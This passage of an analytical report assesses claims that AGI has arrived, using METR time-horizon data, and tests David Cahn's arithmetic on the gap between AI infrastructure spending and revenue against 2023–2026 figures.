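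The definition is useful to a founder deciding what to build, because it focuses on whether a customer can hand over a goal instead of a list of steps. As a claim about AGI it is nearly empty, since it doesn't specify which things the AI must figure out or how often the AI must succeed. Huang and Grady admit that agents still invent facts and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction, but these failures don't disqualify the agents under their definition. They set a higher bar in "The New Ideas Needed for AGI", published on Sequoia's website in July 2024, where they wrote that true general intelligence might need a certainty in reasoning that language can't provide. Two days after declaring that AGI had arrived, they warned founders not to expect it to solve problems by itself, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang declare AGI has arrived* (2026). It would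 have been clearer to say that coding agents had become good enough to build businesses on.

The essay's forecast rests on better evidence. METR, a research organisation, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models, as emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it should complete half the time. METR had found that this horizon doubled about every seven months. Grady and Huang start from agents that can work reliably for about 30 minutes in January 2026. Four doublings, which take 28 months, would bring that to eight hours, or a day's work, in May 2028. At the same rate, agents would manage a year's work by early 2033 and a century's work around the end of 2036, close to the essay's dates of 2034 and 2037.

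The forecast of 2028 was too late for software. The seven-month doubling time was already going out of date. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from METR's January 2026 update that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months. At that rate, a 30-minute horizon would reach eight hours in the spring of 2027. On the 50% measure, horizons passed eight hours even earlier. Opus 4.5 stood at almost five hours a few weeks before the essay, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, and in February 2026 METR put its successor, Opus 4.6, at 14 and a half hours.

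A great deal depends on the word "reliably", however. For tasks that Opus 4.6 should finish 80% of the time, METR's February estimate was only 63 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that connects the two figures. If *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon for success rate *p* is

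*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The two estimates for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.53, and the formula gives a horizon of about 14 minutes for 90% success. An employer who needs nine jobs in ten done properly would have found the agents of early 2026 much less impressive than the headline figure suggested. By December they often finished day-long software tasks, but not often enough for most people to call them reliable.

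The measurements are also least certain for the newest models, which matter most to the forecast. METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026, after publishing the February figures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the newest models fail relatively few of its tasks, which makes it hard to tell how much harder a task they could complete. Nobody has tested an agent on a year-long task, let alone a century-long one, so the 2037 date is only an extrapolation.

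The trend also doesn't support the story that takes up much of the essay, in which a founder asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. Over 31 minutes, the agent searches LinkedIn, decides that job titles reveal little, and looks for good conference speakers instead. It checks which of them post well on Twitter and which have recently gone quiet, then chooses one woman and drafts her an email.

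Those 31 minutes are the agent's running time, whereas METR measures how long the task would take a person. The essay mixes the two measures when it goes from agents that "work reliably for ~30 minutes" to tasks that take human experts a day. Recruiting is also outside METR's main set of tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that time horizons in other fields have grown similarly but differ in length.

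Grady and Huang don't name the founder or the agent, and they don't say whether the woman replied or was good at the job. To find out whether an agent can do a recruiter's work, someone would have to give the same 50 vacancies to agents and recruiters, then count how many of the people each group found were hired and still in the job a year later.

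## The revenue gap: David Cahn's arithmetic and forecasts, 2023 to 2026

Huang and Grady looked for AI products that customers would pay for, and Cahn estimated how much those customers would have to pay. His estimate is easy to redo because its only input is the sales of the chipmaker Nvidia, but it depends heavily on a few assumptions.

### From chip sales to required revenue

*AI's $200B Question*, which Cahn published in September 2023, starts from a forecast that Nvidia would soon be selling AI chips at a rate of $50 billion a year. Cahn reckoned that running a chip in a data centre costs about as much as buying it, so $50 billion of chips meant $100 billion of data-centre costs. He assumed that the companies using the computing, such as a start-up with an AI product, need a gross margin of 50%, meaning that computing takes half of their revenue. To cover $100 billion of costs, they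 would have to collect $200 billion from customers.

In general, if *N* is Nvidia's yearly rate of data-centre sales, *c* is the total data-centre cost for each dollar of chips, and *m* is the gross margin, the required revenue *R* is

*R* = *N* × *c* / (1 − *m*)

Cahn sets *c* at 2 and *m* at 0.5, so *R* is always four times Nvidia's sales.

He then subtracted the AI revenue he could imagine. He assumed $10 billion a year each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla, then added the $1 billion that OpenAI reportedly earned. The total was $71 billion, leaving $129 billion, which he called a "$125B+ hole". In *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* (Sequoia, June 2025), he admitted that his figures for the big companies had probably been too high, so the real gap was probably larger.

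The table shows his four estimates. The Nvidia figures for 2024 and 2026 are a quarter of his totals, because he didn't state them.

| Date | Nvidia's yearly sales rate | Required revenue | Largest AI lab revenue he cited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion | OpenAI, $1 billion | 200 |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion | OpenAI, $3.4 billion | 176 |
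| June 2025 | $210 billion | $840 billion | OpenAI, $10 billion | 84 |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $1.5 trillion | Anthropic, $60 billion (rumoured) | 25 |

The last column divides a lifetime sum by one year's revenue, so only its trend means much. Required revenue rose 7.5-fold, while the leading lab's revenue rose about 60-fold. The gap has narrowed in proportion, though it has widened in dollars, which is the only measure Cahn's headlines report.

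Nvidia's latest results push the figure up again, by this report's calculation rather than Cahn's. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion, or about 93%, came from data centres. Four such quarters would bring in $430 billion from data centres, for which Cahn's formula gives roughly $1.7 trillion. Cahn prefers to use the forecast for the final quarter. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in that quarter, which has an extra week, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Adjusting for the extra week and assuming the same share from data centres gives about $1.8 trillion.

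Cahn checks his result by doubling the yearly capital expenditure of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Doubling a year of spending at that rate also gives about $1.7 trillion. The match is partly luck, since Nvidia has other customers and the four companies buy other chips.

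Cahn overstates his case when he calls his arithmetic "consistent and predictive across both methodologies", because neither method predicts whether customers will pay. Chips make up a large part of capital expenditure, so the agreement between the two methods supports only his assumption that chips are about half the cost of a data centre.

The second method is also useful because it relies on customers' spending, not Nvidia's reported sales. In November 2026 the press reported that US securities regulators were looking into Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. If Nvidia turned out to have overstated its sales, only the first estimate would fall.

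### A lifetime sum, not a yearly one

Cahn's figure covers the equipment's whole working life, but readers often mistake it for a yearly target. For instance, Dubach writes in *AI Capex Arms Race* that Cahn calculated a need for $600 billion "in annual revenue".

The revenue that one year's purchases must earn over their lifetime equals the revenue the industry needs each year only when spending is steady. Suppose equipment lasts four years and companies buy the same amount every year. One year's purchases must bring in $1.5 trillion over four years, or $375 billion a year. Four years' purchases are in use at any time, so the industry as a whole needs $1.5 trillion a year.

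Spending has been uneven. Cahn's four estimates, one for each year from 2023 to 2026, total $3.14 trillion. If the equipment lasts four years, customers would need to pay about $785 billion a year for it, roughly half the latest headline figure.

The $3 trillion in Cahn's July 2026 update also comes from that sum, and is the lifetime requirement for everything the industry has built since ChatGPT's release, including the latest $1.5 trillion. He adds that a precise total would use sales over the past twelve months instead of annualizing the latest rate. Since sales were rising, this would lower both the $3 trillion and the $785 billion somewhat.

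According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, OpenAI and Anthropic were on track in July for a combined run-rate revenue of over $200 billion by the end of 2026. That would be about a quarter of $785 billion. Other companies also sell AI, and Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong cloud growth at Alphabet and Microsoft. But adding all of that growth to the labs' revenue would count some money twice, because when a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Google for computing, the same dollar appears in both companies' sales.

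The gap is real, and the revenue needed to close it keeps rising. Nvidia now expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year. To close the gap, AI revenue would have to grow faster than that for a while, as it did in the first half of 2026.

### Objections to the formula

The revenue needed to justify AI investment depends heavily on the multiplier used. Cahn's second method requires two dollars of revenue for each dollar of capital expenditure. Wiblin's simpler rule is that $600 billion of yearly AI investment needs about $600 billion of yearly revenue. At a Milken Institute conference (2026), the panellist Matthieu Courtecuisse said that $1 trillion of investment required $5 trillion of revenue. Applied to the $750 billion that Cahn uses for 2026, these rules give required revenue of between $750 billion and $3.75 trillion.

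The margin, *m*, is the weakest part of the formula. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. If *m* is 0.7, the formula gives $2.9 trillion on Nvidia's October-quarter sales, so the industry appears further from payback as Anthropic becomes more profitable, when it should appear closer. *m* should be the lowest margin at which AI companies can stay in business and keep paying for research, and nobody knows what that is. With no margin at all, customers would need to pay only $860 billion to cover the data centres.

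Cahn has also changed what the margin covers. In 2023 it covered only the company selling the AI product, and he noted that any profit for the cloud company would be extra. By 2026 the same 50% covered both companies. His later estimates are therefore more lenient than his first, so the rise from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion slightly understates the growth.

Some commenters challenged the first doubling, which accounts for costs other than chips. Cahn replied in June 2024 that Nvidia had given the same ratio in a presentation to analysts. He now thinks doubling chip sales will increasingly underestimate the total cost. Memory has become much more expensive, and Nvidia's sales don't include the chips that Google and others design for themselves.

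Other readers accepted the arithmetic and compared data centres to railways, which were also built before there was enough traffic to fill them. Cahn agrees that demand will come. But he says the owner of the tracks between San Francisco and Los Angeles faces little competition, while data centres rent out much the same computing by the hour. He expected them to undercut each other until prices fell to the cost of running the machines, as often happens with airlines. He also notes that many railway investors lost their money, which shows that a useful technology is not necessarily a profitable one.

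Cahn's argument depends on a glut, but so far the market has not behaved as he expected. The rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, according to Wiblin. Wiblin suggests that AI has become useful faster than manufacturers can make chips, because the number of machines that print them grows by only about 20% a year. Data-centre owners have pricing power as long as the shortage lasts.

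The same evidence counts against Cahn's point about depreciation, the loss of an asset's value over time. He argued that railroad tracks wear out slowly, while each new generation of chips makes the last one worth less, and that investors were overestimating what an H100 bought in 2024 would be worth three or four years later. He could still be right, since those years are 2027 and 2028. But Wiblin reports that many AI chips are in full use six to eight years after they were made. A longer life doesn't change Cahn's lifetime total, but it gives customers more time to pay it. Over eight years, the $3.14 trillion comes to about $390 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning half of that.

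An objection that is harder to answer is that some returns on AI spending never appear as AI revenue. Meta plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly a fifth of the four companies' total, and it earns most of its money from advertising. If AI makes its adverts more effective, the gain is counted as advertising sales. Cahn did allow Meta $10 billion of AI revenue in 2023, but its planned spending for 2026 is about 14 times that. Some of the spending is also defensive. In Sequoia's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* (2024), Cahn explains that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were protecting their positions in a $250 billion cloud market, and that overbuilding "may be perfectly rational" for them. Keeping a customer who would otherwise have left is a return on investment, but it doesn't increase sales. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than Cahn's method suggests, though outsiders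 can't easily measure by how much.

### Forecasts of overbuilding

An industry that builds before it sells will always have a gap between what it has spent and what it has earned, so Cahn's arithmetic alone doesn't show overbuilding. That conclusion also requires predictions about demand, prices and how long the equipment will last. Cahn still put "GPU capacity is getting overbuilt" at the top of his first essay, and his forecasts have been less accurate than his arithmetic.

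In June 2024 Cahn expected Nvidia's B100, a chip with 2.5 times the performance at a 25% higher price, to set off "a final surge in demand". The surge came but was not the last, and Nvidia's yearly rate of data-centre sales has nearly tripled since then.

In December 2024, Cahn predicted in Sequoia Capital's "AI in 2025" that capital expenditure would begin to stabilise in 2025, which was his clearest miss. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest spenders spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, against an average of about $63 billion a quarter in 2024. Cahn reasoned that the companies watch each other closely and would welcome a pause together. A few months earlier, he had argued that each of them escalates whenever a rival does. If the same rivalry can lead to either escalation or a pause, it is not much help in forecasting which will happen.

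Cahn did better on the price of computing, at least for a year. He said prices would keep falling in 2025. Wiblin puts the H100's rent in July 2026, after the 50% rise, only slightly above its level two years earlier, so it must have fallen by nearly a third before the rise. Start-ups therefore had cheap computing in 2025, but no longer had it in 2026.

Cahn's forecast that AI search would spread in 2025 was probably right, but he defined search so broadly that the forecast was hard to get wrong. He counted Midjourney as search over images and GitHub Copilot as search over code, and by that standard almost any popular AI product would count as search. By June 2025 he was writing that ChatGPT had become part of day-to-day life.

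Cahn's *AI in 2026* predicted that many data centres would fall behind schedule that year because suppliers of chips, generators and cooling units, and the skilled labour force, had not grown fast enough. There is some support for this, as Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion in October and blamed late deliveries of capacity by other companies. But the cut was only 3% of its budget, and the four companies' combined spending still set a record. Nvidia also credited its higher growth forecast partly to greater support from suppliers. Cahn's prediction is partly right at best, and a count of projects opening late would test it better than spending does.

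The same essay predicted that people would begin to talk about start-ups going from nothing to $1 billion in revenue. Anthropic's far larger growth doesn't prove this right, because its revenue had passed $5 billion before Cahn made the prediction. The prediction remains undecided until someone counts the application companies that have reached $1 billion. His broader claim that people would adopt AI faster in 2026 was plainly right.

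*The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by November 20, 2026, Nvidia's shares had lost 40% in a month and investors were asking whether the spending would pay off. Cahn had said in 2024 that a reckoning would mainly hurt investors. However, Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned and regulators were examining its books, so the fall is weak evidence that companies had built too many data centres.

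### Cahn and his colleagues on AGI

Cahn's 2025 essay *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* argued that only AGI could justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade, including data centres using 100 or even 250 gigawatts. He thought progress had tapered off despite much larger training clusters, and that spending was rising while scientists' expectations were falling. In December he reported a new consensus that AGI would arrive in the 2030s at the earliest, citing podcast interviews with the researchers Richard Sutton, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever. About six weeks later, Grady and Huang declared on the same Sequoia website that AGI had arrived.

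Most of the contradiction comes from different uses of the term "AGI". Grady and Huang meant an AI that can figure things out. Cahn gave no definition, but he wrote of "a new godlike intelligence" and of a moment that would carry the world straight to the finish line. Coding agents in January 2026 could meet Grady and Huang's standard and still fall far short of Cahn's.

Cahn also disagreed with Grady and Huang about what would happen next, and on this they were right. He expected the pessimism about AGI to spread beyond Silicon Valley in 2026, but it was already going out of date. Karpathy, one of the three people Cahn had cited, called AI agents slop in October 2025, but by December he was describing them as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin called his own explanation of why experts had become more pessimistic possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. He also cites an index of 40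 tests on which AI had been improving two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, so the slowdown that Cahn described in 2025 was mostly a change of mood. Wiblin still doubts that success on well-specified programming tasks will soon carry over to messy work, so Cahn could still be right about his later date for a stronger kind of AGI.

By July 2026 Cahn had accepted part of his colleagues' case. He attributed renewed growth in capital spending to "long-horizon agentic capabilities" and wrote that AI coding offered a clearer way to earn back the cost of data centres than had existed when he began the series. A year earlier he had seen AGI as the only way to do so. His new position doesn't strictly contradict the 2025 essay, which was about plans for the next decade, not what companies had already built. Wiblin goes further and thinks the industry might become profitable without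 superintelligence if current trends last another couple of years.

The two sides never really disagreed about where to invest. Cahn's first essay urged founders to think less about infrastructure and more about "end-customer value", and Huang and Grady quoted him in "Act Two" the same month. He has always treated the revenue gap as an opportunity for start-ups.

Their numbers are somewhat hard to reconcile, though. If AI replaced every service in Grady's market at a quarter of the old price, it would bring in several times the $785 billion a year needed to pay for the data centres. At the three cents on the dollar that Beliūnas reports, it would bring in less than $785 billion, so even complete success for Huang and Grady's start-ups would not cover the cost of equipment that lasts four years.
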